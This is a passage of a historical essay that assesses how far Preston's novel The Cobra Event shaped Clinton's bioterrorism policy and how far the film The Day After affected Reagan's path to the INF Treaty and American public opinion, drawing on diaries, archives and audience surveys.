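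The steps from the novel to the meeting are well documented, but the stockpile doesn't fit the plot well. The Cobra virus is new, so no stockpile could have included a vaccine against it. A reserve of existing drugs is a response to known diseases such as anthrax, and to the gap that officials found. Clinton was closer to the novel when he talked about genetics. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he imagined terrorists hiring "a genius scientist" to alter anthrax so that no existing treatment would work. He hoped that genetic analysis of a blood sample would one day reveal the change and show doctors how to adjust the vaccine. This idea might have come from Preston, but Clinton had also consulted people who worked on the human genome.

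### The other reasons Clinton had

Miller and Broad, who co-wrote *Germs*, asked Clinton how he had become interested. He began with terrorism, including the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the Oklahoma City bombing. He then cited the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had left behind large biological and chemical weapons programmes and scientists who needed work. He mentioned Preston's novel only after these and a digression about computer hackers. Later he brought up Iraq, whose declarations about chemical weapons the United Nations inspectors did not believe. He also repeated a joke by Sandy Berger, his national security adviser, that nobody else in the White House had been thinking about these threats when Clinton started talking about them six years earlier, which would have been in 1993, four years before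 the novel.

Politicians like to say they worried about a threat early, and by January 1999 Clinton had a reason to play down the novel's influence. Two months earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) had called his bioterrorism plans "an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". Still, the other causes were real, and people could draw conclusions from the Tokyo attack without reading a novel. Work was also under way before the April meeting. Papers that the U.S. Senate later printed include a consultation on anthrax vaccines from 15 January 1998.

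The dates help to separate these causes. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and the Tokyo and Oklahoma City attacks happened in 1995, so the novel, rather than any of these events, explains why Clinton called in the scientists in the spring of 1998. The novel explains less about the funding, because terrorists bombed two American embassies in Africa that August, between the meeting and the budget, and Congress had to approve the spending. Other measures from the same spring had nothing to do with Preston. For example, a directive of 22 May on protecting critical infrastructure followed the findings of a commission that had reported in October 1997, the month the novel came out.

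*The Cobra Event* therefore probably helped prompt the roundtable, but its link to the stockpile is weaker. The novel seems to have turned a general worry about terrorism into a specific question about germs, and to have led Clinton to ask it that winter.

### The question the novel raised

Clinton wanted to know whether a terrorist could do what Preston's villain does, so the inquiry addressed that question rather than which infectious disease was most likely to kill a large number of Americans. In the interview, his examples were a crop duster spraying a crowd in Washington and a man walking around a city with a briefcase full of vials. Preston saw that this focus was too narrow. In an essay for Time in November 1999, he wrote that viruses were moving into the human population without any help from terrorists, and that air travel would bring a new one from a tropical megacity to New York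 within days or weeks.

How much this mattered depends on how far the two kinds of preparation overlap. Clinton did talk about helping local health services recognise and treat an outbreak, which is useful whatever its source. The stockpile was also flexible. Its first task was to prepare for possible disruption to medical supplies from the Y2K computer bug, and during COVID-19 the government ordered 500 million respirator masks for it. But the government placed that order amid doubts that the country had enough supplies, more than twenty years after Clinton had provided money for drugs and vaccines.

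When Miller and Broad raised the suspicion that the Pentagon was inventing threats to get money, Clinton said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if nothing had happened in twenty years and critics could call him a kook. That is a fair answer, but it applies equally to any threat in any thriller, so a president can't use it to decide which novels deserve an inquiry. The case for an inquiry has to rest on what the experts report.

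Clinton took the novel seriously partly because it seemed to be partly based on fact. He found it interesting, "especially when [Preston] said what his sources were". Liptak's extract from *Germs* mentions that Preston had thanked more than a hundred experts, including officials in Clinton's administration. As with Ware and *WarGames*, some of the knowledge in the story had come from the kind of people the president then asked to check it, so their agreement with the book is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

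Clinton had also read *The Hot Zone*, Preston's earlier book about Ebola, which he called "a fact book". It interested him too, but he took the novel to Hamre. One reader's response to two books is weak evidence, but people may see no need to check a true account, while a novel that seems well researched leaves them wondering whether its plot could happen, and a president has staff who can find out. Most thrillers don't prompt that kind of check. In the same interview, Clinton mentioned another novel, whose title he couldn't remember, about terrorists who shut down the telephone networks in the Northeast and the Midwest.

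## The Day After, Ronald Reagan and the INF Treaty

After *WarGames*, Reagan asked a question that officials could answer, whereas *The Day After* supposedly influenced his policy by changing how he felt about nuclear war. The strongest version of this claim is that the film turned a president who thought a nuclear war was winnable into one who signed the INF Treaty. Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987, more than four years after he saw the film. It eliminated the American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

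### The making of the film

According to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), ABC television executive Brandon Stoddard got the idea for *The Day After* from watching *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. Jimmy Carter was still president, so the project didn't begin as a protest against Reagan.

Stoddard called the film apolitical, and he didn't want scenes in the president's bunker or the war rooms. Screenwriter Edward Hume's reading list was less neutral. It included books by disarmament campaigners, among them Helen Caldicott, and two government publications on the effects of nuclear weapons. One of these, a 1979 congressional report, expressed doubt that any plan to help Americans after a nuclear exchange would work.

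ABC offered the job of directing *The Day After* to others before Nicholas Meyer, who had just made a *Star Trek* film. In *TWELVE WORDS THAT CHANGED MY LIFE*, Meyer writes that he expected the project to collapse and took it only because his psychoanalyst said it was "where we find out who you really are." ABC cut the planned four-hour miniseries to about two hours, partly to save money, and at one point fired Meyer, then rehired him.

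The film takes place in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, near fields of American missile silos. A doctor named Russell Oakes commutes between the two. A farming family, the Dahlbergs, are preparing for a wedding while radio and television report a worsening crisis over Germany. Then the American missiles launch and Soviet missiles strike the area. The film leaves it unclear who started the war. The second half is about radiation sickness, dead livestock and a government that tells farmers to scrape off their topsoil and start planting again. Squatters kill the Dahlberg father. Oakes, who is dying, finds the ruins of his house and weeps while a stranger comforts him.

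The film did have a political target. Early in Reagan's presidency, some of his officials had said that a nuclear war would be easy to survive. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in holes covered with doors and earth, and said that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it." Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to "call Ronald Reagan a liar." But the film takes no position on any weapon or treaty. The script at one stage mentioned the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Western Europe and that the INF Treaty later abolished. Supporters of deterrence thought the line inflammatory, and the filmmakers dropped it.

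### What Reagan wrote at the time

Craig (2023) reports in Military History Now that Reagan asked to see *The Day After* over his chief of staff's objections, and that ABC's lawyers had sent the White House a copy on request. Reagan watched it at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast.

Reagan wrote about the film the same day. He called it powerful and "very effective", and said it "left me greatly depressed." He noted that ABC hadn't sold any of its 25 advertising spots and said he could see why. His own reaction was that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Craig quotes Reagan's remark about being depressed but omits what he wrote about needing a deterrent.

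The second half of that sentence is what a peacemaker would write, but the first half describes the policy Reagan already had. He evidently saw no conflict between the two. Someone who believes that strong forces prevent war will respond to a film about nuclear war by wanting strong forces.

Two days after watching the film, Reagan had a chance to change his negotiating position. American and Soviet negotiators were discussing intermediate-range missiles in Geneva, the Soviets were threatening to leave, and some of Reagan's officials wanted to make a new offer. *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Granieri's essay on the American road to the treaty, quotes Reagan's diary for 12 October, where he called this "lousy negotiating strategy" and refused to change his proposals "every time they say nyet." Two days is a short time for a film to change a president's policy, but if it had made him eager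 for a deal, one would expect some sign of it here.

Reagan wrote about the film again on 18 November, two days before the broadcast. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was going to appear on ABC right after it. Reagan wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the government must carry on as before.

In the rest of that entry, Reagan wrote that he and Shultz had talked about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them America had no such intention. He also described "a most sobering experience" in the Situation Room, where Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General Vessey briefed him on the complete American plan for a nuclear attack. He dismissed the film as propaganda and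 worried about nuclear war on the same day, but didn't connect the two.

### From the zero option to the treaty

The INF Treaty settled a dispute that began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union started deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in response, while offering to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled the ones it already had.

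| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option |
| 26 February 1982 | Reagan receives his first full briefing on the nuclear war plan |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), a programme to develop defences against missiles |
| 1 September 1983 | The Soviet air force shoots down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
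| Early November 1983 | NATO practises for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer |
| 18 November 1983 | Weinberger and Vessey brief Reagan on the war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| Late November 1983 | Pershing II missiles start to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the Geneva talks |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
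| 11 March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes the Soviet leader |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| 11–12 October 1986 | They nearly agree to abolish nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, in Iceland |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty in Washington |

The treaty was recognisably what Reagan had proposed in 1981, almost two years before he saw the film. So the film can't have given him the idea, though it might have changed how much he wanted it.

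### The case that the film changed him

Craig makes the fullest argument for the film's influence, in the article and in a 2024 book, *Apocalypse Television*, whose subtitle says that *The Day After* helped end the Cold War. He argues more carefully than the subtitle that the events of autumn 1983, with the screening as one of several causes, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy." The Arms Control Association's review of the book says Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "deeply affected". The entry actually says "greatly depressed", which is weaker evidence that he changed his mind.

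Craig's best evidence that the film stayed with Reagan is a passage from Reagan's 1990 memoir. Looking back at the war-plan briefing, Reagan wrote that its sequence of events resembled the one in the ABC film in several ways, and that it could lead to the end of civilisation. He was evidently still thinking about the film seven years later, but he didn't write that it had changed his mind or led to the briefing. His diary shows that it couldn't have led to the briefing, because the Joint Chiefs had been working on the plan for two years in response to a request he made in October 1981.

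The political scientist Beth Fischer made a scholarly case for this argument in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). As American Foreign Relations summarises it, Fischer held that by January 1984 Reagan had begun to drop his hard-line rhetoric because he realised that confrontation could get out of control and end in nuclear war. She attributed this realisation to three events: the destruction of the airliner, which showed how a series of human errors might cause a disaster; *The Day After*; and Able Archer, which reportedly alarmed the Soviet leadership.

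Meyer goes much further than either of them. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes him as saying that the film may have prevented one. In his own essay he writes that Reagan came to power believing in a "winnable" nuclear war, saw the film, recorded his shock, flew to Iceland and signed the treaty. This conflates two meetings, since Reagan and Gorbachev left Iceland without an agreement and signed the treaty in Washington fourteen months later. The story is still spreading. In 2026 the actor Jeff Daniels, who plays Reagan in a new film about Reykjavik, wrote in a column on Jewish World Review that *The Day After* had changed Reagan's view of whether a nuclear war was winnable.

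People who tell this story often add that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram after the summit, which Meyer has called a myth. It supposedly read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." A newspaper in Lawrence was reporting this by 2003. If the telegram existed, it would be Reagan's own admission, though a polite one, that the film had influence. But Meyer told an interviewer in 2010 that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written him. He also wondered whether the legend had grown out of some editing notes from the White House, which may have been a joke. His correction is less widely known than the quotation.

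### Was he bluffing before he saw it?

The film could still have contributed to the treaty even though Reagan proposed the zero option before it aired. Perhaps he made the offer as propaganda in 1981 and came to mean it only after the film had frightened him.

Some of Reagan's own officials thought the offer was a bluff. In an essay for Boston Review, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes Thomas Graham, an arms control official, who said the administration wanted to make sure the negotiations failed and the missiles were deployed. The Soviets would have had to give up 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy some that the Americans hadn't yet built. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the offer, recalled that Weinberger had been afraid the Soviets would accept it. Margaret Thatcher later admitted that she had gone along with it in the hope that they never would. In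 March 1983 Shultz persuaded Reagan to set the offer aside and propose equal numbers of missiles.

Reagan seems to have opposed nuclear weapons long before he saw *The Day After*. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, dates his hatred of them to 1945. That December, Reagan, then a film actor, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a rally in Hollywood, but his studio stopped him. When scientists showed him a missile defence system in 1967, he liked the idea but objected to using nuclear warheads to destroy incoming ones. As governor of California he often told his aides that nuclear weapons should be eliminated, and several of those aides followed him to the White House. He also came to believe that the Bible's account of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, but that people could still avoid it.

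Lettow was speaking at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute, on what would have been Reagan's 95th birthday, so some generosity towards Reagan is to be expected. But Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter*, reaches much the same conclusion, despite being sceptical when he first read Lettow's book. Wilson compiles the State Department's official volumes of Reagan-era documents, and says he has become more convinced as he has dug into the records over twenty years. His examples include minutes from December 1984 that give Reagan's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and a speech to Japan's parliament in November 1983 in which Reagan called this a dream. Both come after the screening, so they can't settle what Reagan believed before it, and Lettow's older evidence matters more on that question.

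Meyer's claim about winnable war is easier to check, and it is wrong. Reagan told reporters on 31 March 1982 that he didn't believe there could be any winners in a nuclear war. On 17 April, eighteen months before he saw *The Day After*, he said in a radio address that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Wittner shows that the White House was trying to calm public fears at the time, so Reagan had political reasons to say this. Even so, he had taken the position in public, and he repeated the sentence with Gorbachev in 1985.

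By then he had also received briefings on the actual plan for nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes the first full one, on 26 February 1982. The declassified outline includes an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if they had no civil defence. Over the following week the government rehearsed a nuclear war, and Reagan sat in on some of it. In the scenario, an attack on Washington killed the president, played by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Nobody knows what Reagan thought of this. The archive suggests that the briefings may have made him more hostile to nuclear weapons, but this is a guess, as it is when people say the same about the film.

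Reagan's diplomacy had also started to change before October 1983. That February, Shultz arranged for him to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, against the wishes of Reagan's national security staff. They talked for two hours, and Shultz thought that Reagan thoroughly enjoyed it. They discussed, among other things, a small group of Pentecostal Christians who had lived in the American embassy in Moscow for five years because the Soviets wouldn't let them emigrate. Over the next few months Moscow let them go, and Reagan kept a promise not to boast about it. American Foreign Relations offers this as an objection to Fischer's account. Granieri notes that Fischer has since revised that account significantly. He argues that the arms build-up and the wish for disarmament always went together in Reagan's mind, but that people noticed only the build-up.

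This argument can be taken too far. Reagan approved an enormous arms build-up, and in 1982 he accused "Soviet agents" of starting the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, under which both sides would stop making nuclear weapons. A belief he had held for forty years can't by itself explain why he did more about it in 1984 than in 1981. But he already knew before the film that nuclear war would be horrible. According to a post by the Cold War Research Network, he remarked after the broadcast that it "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

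### The speech of January 1984

If the film affected any of Reagan's decisions, it was most likely his speech of 16 January 1984. The speech came three months after the screening and was clearly friendlier than what he had been saying. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms, and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms." He ended by imagining an American couple and a Russian couple who meet by chance and find that they care about the same things. According to Wittner, Reagan wrote this emotional conclusion himself, and his handwritten draft survives.

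Like *The Day After*, the ending leaves out the leaders and focuses on families. The resemblance is faint, though, since Reagan had always liked to make a point with a story about ordinary people, and the families in his passage live in peace, with no mention of what would happen to them in a nuclear war.

Others have attributed the speech to the Able Archer exercise. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, write that the KGB warned the Kremlin that the exercise might be cover for a surprise attack. They say the Soviet reaction shocked Reagan and prompted the speech. In Craig's more alarming version, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, lay in hospital with his finger trembling on the nuclear button.

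The historian Simon Miles disputes that there was a near-war. In a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he used archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that its officers watched the exercise calmly. He also found that the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly raised the alarm was far from operational at the time. If Miles is right, the world was not close to nuclear war when the film reached Reagan, and the story is much less dramatic.

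Able Archer could still have affected Reagan, because he could only respond to what he believed about the Soviets. But the timing again casts some doubt on its influence. The speech came about ten weeks after the exercise, and the National Security Archive says that his administration dismissed the war scare at first and took it seriously only later. Reagan wrote about Soviet paranoia in his diary on 18 November, so the subject was on his mind, but the entry doesn't mention the exercise. He may have been thinking about the airliner or about Soviet behaviour in general.

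Wittner has a simpler explanation, that Reagan was responding to political pressure. The compromise offer of March 1983 had failed, huge demonstrations against the new missiles were taking place across Western Europe, and Shultz thought that "we could not leave matters as they stood." Reagan decided to give a major speech about a world without nuclear weapons, and went ahead although officials advised against anything so radical. He also faced an election in November 1984, and his pollster, Richard Wirthlin, considered the public's fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability".

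The speech's main author, Jack Matlock, was a Soviet specialist who had joined the White House staff some months earlier. He recalled hearing when he was hired that the president had "decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets." Wittner doesn't say when that was, so it could have been shortly before or after the screening. If it was before, Reagan had already made the decision that people credit to the film.

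In mid-1983 Weinberger and Vessey took leading parts in a Pentagon war game called Proud Prophet. They followed the standard policies for a crisis, and the game ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. Paul Bracken, who has written about the game, believes that it moderated the administration's language. The National Security Archive is more cautious, because the government has released little of the report and nobody knows whether Weinberger told Reagan about it. As an explanation for the speech, the game fits official policy much better than the film does, but only the film is known to have reached Reagan.

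### How the treaty came about

The speech did not produce a treaty. Reagan needed a Soviet leader who wanted one, and the first three he dealt with died in office. Shultz had already persuaded the Soviets to return to the arms talks when Gorbachev took over in March 1985. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to pay for reform at home.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan thought it would make a world without nuclear weapons safe, while the Soviets feared it would help America strike first. His fear of nuclear war led him both to offer abolition and to refuse Gorbachev's condition. This is a problem for any theory that a film improves policy by frightening a leader, because the fear doesn't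 determine what the leader will do about it.

Gorbachev ended the deadlock in February 1987 by dropping his demand that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on missile defence. Notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, record him saying that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world." Wittner uses the line to argue that the peace movement deserves much of the credit for the treaty. Protesters frightened allied governments, which pressed Washington for serious talks, and Congress made its votes for new missiles depend on progress in arms control.

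The zero option may have come from the protesters. On the night Reagan announced it, Richard Burt, an assistant secretary of state, told the British campaigner Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that "we got the idea from your banners", which read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20". Burt was at least partly joking, but the banners' demand is much closer to the treaty's terms than anything in *The Day After*.

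The film may have helped the peace movement, since campaigners organised around the broadcast, but by then the zero option was two years old and the marches in Europe were already enormous. Surveys found that the film changed few Americans' opinions. Wittner doesn't mention it, although he has every reason to welcome anything that helped the movement. Soviet television showed the film during the treaty negotiations, but only in May 1987, three months after Gorbachev's offer.

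Other historians put more weight on luck and domestic politics. In November 1986 Americans learned that the administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. By early 1987, Granieri writes, Reagan badly needed a success, and Gorbachev, who also faced critics, offered him one. Granieri still thinks Reagan's convictions were necessary, since a more conventional president might have listened to Henry Kissinger, who was still lobbying against the zero option that spring. Wilson also credits Paul Nitze, the adviser who worked out a plan for the negotiations. The first President Bush credited "peace through strength", an explanation that former Soviet leaders have rejected. These explanations differ widely, but none of them depends on the film.

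### Applying the four tests

Few other claims in this field have such clear evidence that the decision-maker saw the work. Reagan watched the film on a known date, at his own request, before the speech and the treaty.

Reagan's diary is excellent evidence of his mood, but weak evidence that the film changed his policy. The film is depressing, so he would probably have written "greatly depressed" whether or not it went on to affect his decisions. When he wrote about policy, on 10 and 12 October and on 18 November, he concluded that he should carry on. The diary is the best document that supporters of the claim have, yet these comments count against them. They don't refute the claim, because people sometimes misreport their own reasons and an idea can take months to sink in.

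The INF Treaty doesn't closely match what *The Day After* depicts. The film shows missiles launching from silos in Kansas and Missouri, which the treaty didn't cover. The treaty abolished a different class of missile, and the filmmakers had cut their only reference to that class. A closer match might have been a decision to stop claiming that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging shelters, or to reconsider launching the silo missiles on warning of an attack. There are also many other possible explanations for the treaty, and several of them, including the zero option and Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons, predate the film.

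The evidence supports an effect on Reagan's attention, and perhaps on how vividly he imagined a danger he already believed in, but not a change in his beliefs about whether such a war could be won. The film may have contributed slightly to his January 1984 speech, but showing that it probably did would require a reference to it in the drafts, or a colleague who remembered Reagan bringing it up while he worked on them. There is no good evidence that it contributed to the treaty. The historian Luc-André Brunet, in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, mentions a tendency to think that the film must have influenced Reagan especially because he had been an actor. His acting career might have made him a more responsive viewer, but it also makes the story more attractive to people who work in film.

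The memoir suggests a more modest use for *The Day After*, which was to give readers a sense of what Reagan had heard in the Situation Room. The American war plan was secret, so he could hardly describe it in a book, but he could compare it to a film that about 100 million people had watched.

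## What The Day After did to public opinion

Reagan was one of about 100 million people who watched *The Day After*, and disarmament campaigners hoped it would change the views of the whole public. That would be a much bigger influence than those claimed earlier, since Wells had to reach only Szilard. To shift public opinion, a film has to change the minds of millions of people, mostly in the same direction, because a viewer who decides that America needs more missiles cancels out one who decides that it needs fewer.

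A film can raise the salience of nuclear war, meaning how much it is on people's minds, without changing their views on what should be done about it, such as whether to support a nuclear freeze. Surveys of the audience for *The Day After* found a fair increase in salience but almost no change in policy views.

### Why researchers could test it

ABC announced weeks in advance that it would show *The Day After* on the evening of Sunday, 20 November 1983, so researchers could interview people before and after the broadcast. About half the adults in the country watched it. According to Overpeck, 46% of homes with a television tuned in (its rating), as did 62% of homes with a television on at the time (its share). Most films reach their audience over months, which leaves no clear "before" and "after" to compare.

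The test had two flaws. People chose whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers to begin with. The film was also so heavily publicized that even people who never saw it had heard a great deal about it by the time it began. *Newsweek* put it on its cover, and according to a master's thesis by Powell, the National Education Association issued its first "parent advisory", urging parents not to let children watch alone.

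### Opinions about policy

The study covering the shortest period, *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984), reports nationwide telephone interviews with 510 people before the film and 418 after it, all on the night of the broadcast. The questions covered seven topics, including defence spending, a mutual freeze, unilateral disarmament, and how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. Opinions on all seven stayed about the same, even after allowing for age, education, sex and party.

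The survey rules out only a large change in opinion. With samples of that size, a difference had to be about six percentage points for the survey to detect it reliably. If the film had persuaded 4% of its viewers, or four million people, to support the nuclear freeze, the survey could easily have missed the change.

One answer did change, and it helped Reagan. The interviewers asked whether he or Walter Mondale, who was running for the Democratic nomination, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Before the film, nearly 47% of people refused to single out either man. Afterwards 58% refused, a much larger rise than chance would explain. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the journal article from the same project, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their leader when they feel threatened. That label seems too strong,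 since someone can decline to blame Reagan without supporting him. The film's influence is also hard to isolate, because ABC put Reagan's secretary of state on the air as soon as it ended, and some of the people interviewed late that evening had probably seen him.

Other polls had similar results. Overpeck cites one, reported by *Time*, in which support for Reagan's nuclear policies rose after the broadcast and fewer people expected a war.

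Adams later polled viewers of *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. Conservatives might have expected the series to help their side. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank, gives some of the figures. Before the series, 45% of the sample thought the United States spent too much on its military, 15% too little and 39% about the right amount. Among those who watched, the figures afterwards were 42%, 15% and 42%. *The Day After* had alarmed the right and *Amerika* alarmed the left, but neither did much to change opinions about policy.

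### Worry, survival and helplessness

The psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought the polls were misleading because they mainly covered government policy. The psychologists surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient to people. They thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less wish to. They also felt less able to help prevent it, yet were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

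Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, not only among viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy around the film had contributed to its impact. That is plausible, but people also had new reasons to think about nuclear war that were unrelated to the film. That same month, American missiles began to arrive in West Germany and the Soviets walked out of the Geneva talks.

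Schofield and Pavelchak found that people had changed their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was, while Adams found no change. The two studies may not conflict. Adams's "before" interviews took place a few hours before the film, when weeks of publicity would already have had any effect. Schofield and Pavelchak started a fortnight earlier and would have caught some of that effect. They also questioned the same people twice, which makes small changes easier to detect than comparing two separate groups. If publicity explains the difference, much of the film's effect on the public came from the argument about it, and people didn't have to watch it to be affected.

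How salient an issue appears depends on how people are asked about it. For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did. The film seems to have brought the subject to mind without moving it ahead of people's other worries. Miller and Quarles also found that viewers talked about nuclear issues more, but this was because people who already talked about them were more likely to watch. Comparing viewers with non-viewers only after the broadcast would have made it look as if the film had prompted those conversations.

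Some psychologists expected the film to backfire. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would be less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without giving them anything to do about it. Steyaert tested 63 undergraduates before and after they saw the film, along with 316 students who didn't see it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons. Oddly, non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare over the same period. Steyaert speculates that the publicity made them think about the subject too, but less grimly than viewers did, and acknowledges that most similar research found no such effect.

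Viewers were apparently less frightened than people had expected. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group of doctors, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers. Overpeck found that hotlines were mostly quiet. One operator near Washington said that staff had expected a panic but that people "had a thoughtful reaction."

There is also little sign that viewers acted on the intentions they reported to Schofield and Pavelchak. Crossen and colleagues studied behaviour as well as opinions, checking how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They concluded that the film had not mobilised a new campaign against nuclear weapons. Intending to act takes little effort, and people who have just lost confidence that they can make a difference may be particularly unlikely to follow through.

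### Why opinions hardly moved

Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow. Overpeck notes that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in polls, and just as many suspected the Soviets would not honour it. That suspicion is probably more important than the level of support. Americans who disagreed about arms control mostly agreed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and surveys going back to 1945 had found that people imagined total destruction and did not expect to survive. They disagreed about how the Soviets would behave, and the film contains no evidence about that.

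This can't be the whole explanation, because Adams also found no change on defence spending, an issue that still divided Americans in 1987. Viewers seem to have fitted the film to the opinions they already had on that question. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two politically active families, the Levys and the Bartons, through the broadcast. Gene Levy, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it a slap in the face for people who had been complacent. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, but neither could name a specific part they agreed or disagreed with.

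Public fear was also already falling when the film came out. Powell reports that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982. A film shown that year might have reached people while they were still forming their opinions.

### The White House's answer

Reagan's staff expected the film to affect public opinion far more than it did. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House's Office of Policy Information, saw it on 2 November and wrote the next day to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins thought the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion" and urged Meese and the president to watch it as soon as possible. He was apparently unaware that Reagan had seen it more than three weeks earlier.

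Hopkins had drafted an article for the *Wall Street Journal* advising supporters of a strong defence not to mock the film's weak dialogue, attack ABC for showing it or complain about its politics. Hopkins also advised them not to deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble over how bad it would be, since a full-scale war "would end civilization as we know it." Hopkins wanted to concede nearly everything in the film and argue only about the remedy, so that viewers could accept all the horror and still conclude that America needed a strong deterrent. The Air Force, by contrast, had answered *Dr. Strangelove* by denying that its plot could happen.

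He also proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the film, because a speech earlier in the week might attract more viewers to it. In the draft, Reagan describes his arms-reduction proposals and says that everything in *The Day After* could happen even with a freeze, because both sides would keep thousands of warheads. He then describes his hope of intercepting missiles in flight. His point about the freeze was reasonable, and the White House lost nothing by granting that the film was accurate.

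After the film, Secretary of State George Shultz gave the administration's reply from his living room, in an interview with Ted Koppel at the start of *Viewpoint*, a live ABC discussion programme. Shultz called the film a vivid portrayal of the fact that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", and said that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. He said the country had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. David Gergen, the White House communications director, led the wider effort. The Cipher Brief's *Apocalypse Now and Then* describes many spokespeople who tried to present the film as support for Reagan's policies. Gergen himself argued that the film addressed what would happen in a nuclear war and ignored the more important question of how to prevent one.

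White House telephone operators had a script for calls on the evening the film aired. Their forms survive as the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983). The operators were to tell callers that nothing was more important to the president than his work to prevent nuclear war, then ask whether Reagan was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The forms had other headings for callers who opposed nuclear war and supported his efforts, callers who opposed both nuclear war and the president, and callers whom the film had frightened. Some operators wrote in extra headings for people who objected to the film itself. The script was a good way to reassure callers, but the tallies were worthless as a poll.

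Most of the 90-minute *Viewpoint* was a panel discussion among three former senior officials (Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Brent Scowcroft), the conservative editor William F. Buckley, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the writer Elie Wiesel. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death." Members of the studio audience, some of whom had taken notes, asked well-informed questions for the last third of the programme. Viewers who stayed tuned went from seeing Kansas City in ruins to hearing experts argue, which tends to calm people and remind them which side they are on.

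It's hard to tell how much the White House campaign achieved. The one shift Adams found, on Reagan and Mondale, is what Gergen would have wanted, but no study compared people who had heard Shultz with people who had seen only the film. Opinions about policy might well have stayed the same without Shultz. Hopkins and the freeze campaigners had made the same mistake of assuming that horrified viewers would also change their minds.

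### Slow effects and activists

Defenders of the film can fairly reply that these surveys came too soon. People don't usually change their views on defence overnight, and a film might matter more to the few thousand viewers who go on to organise than to the millions who only watch it.

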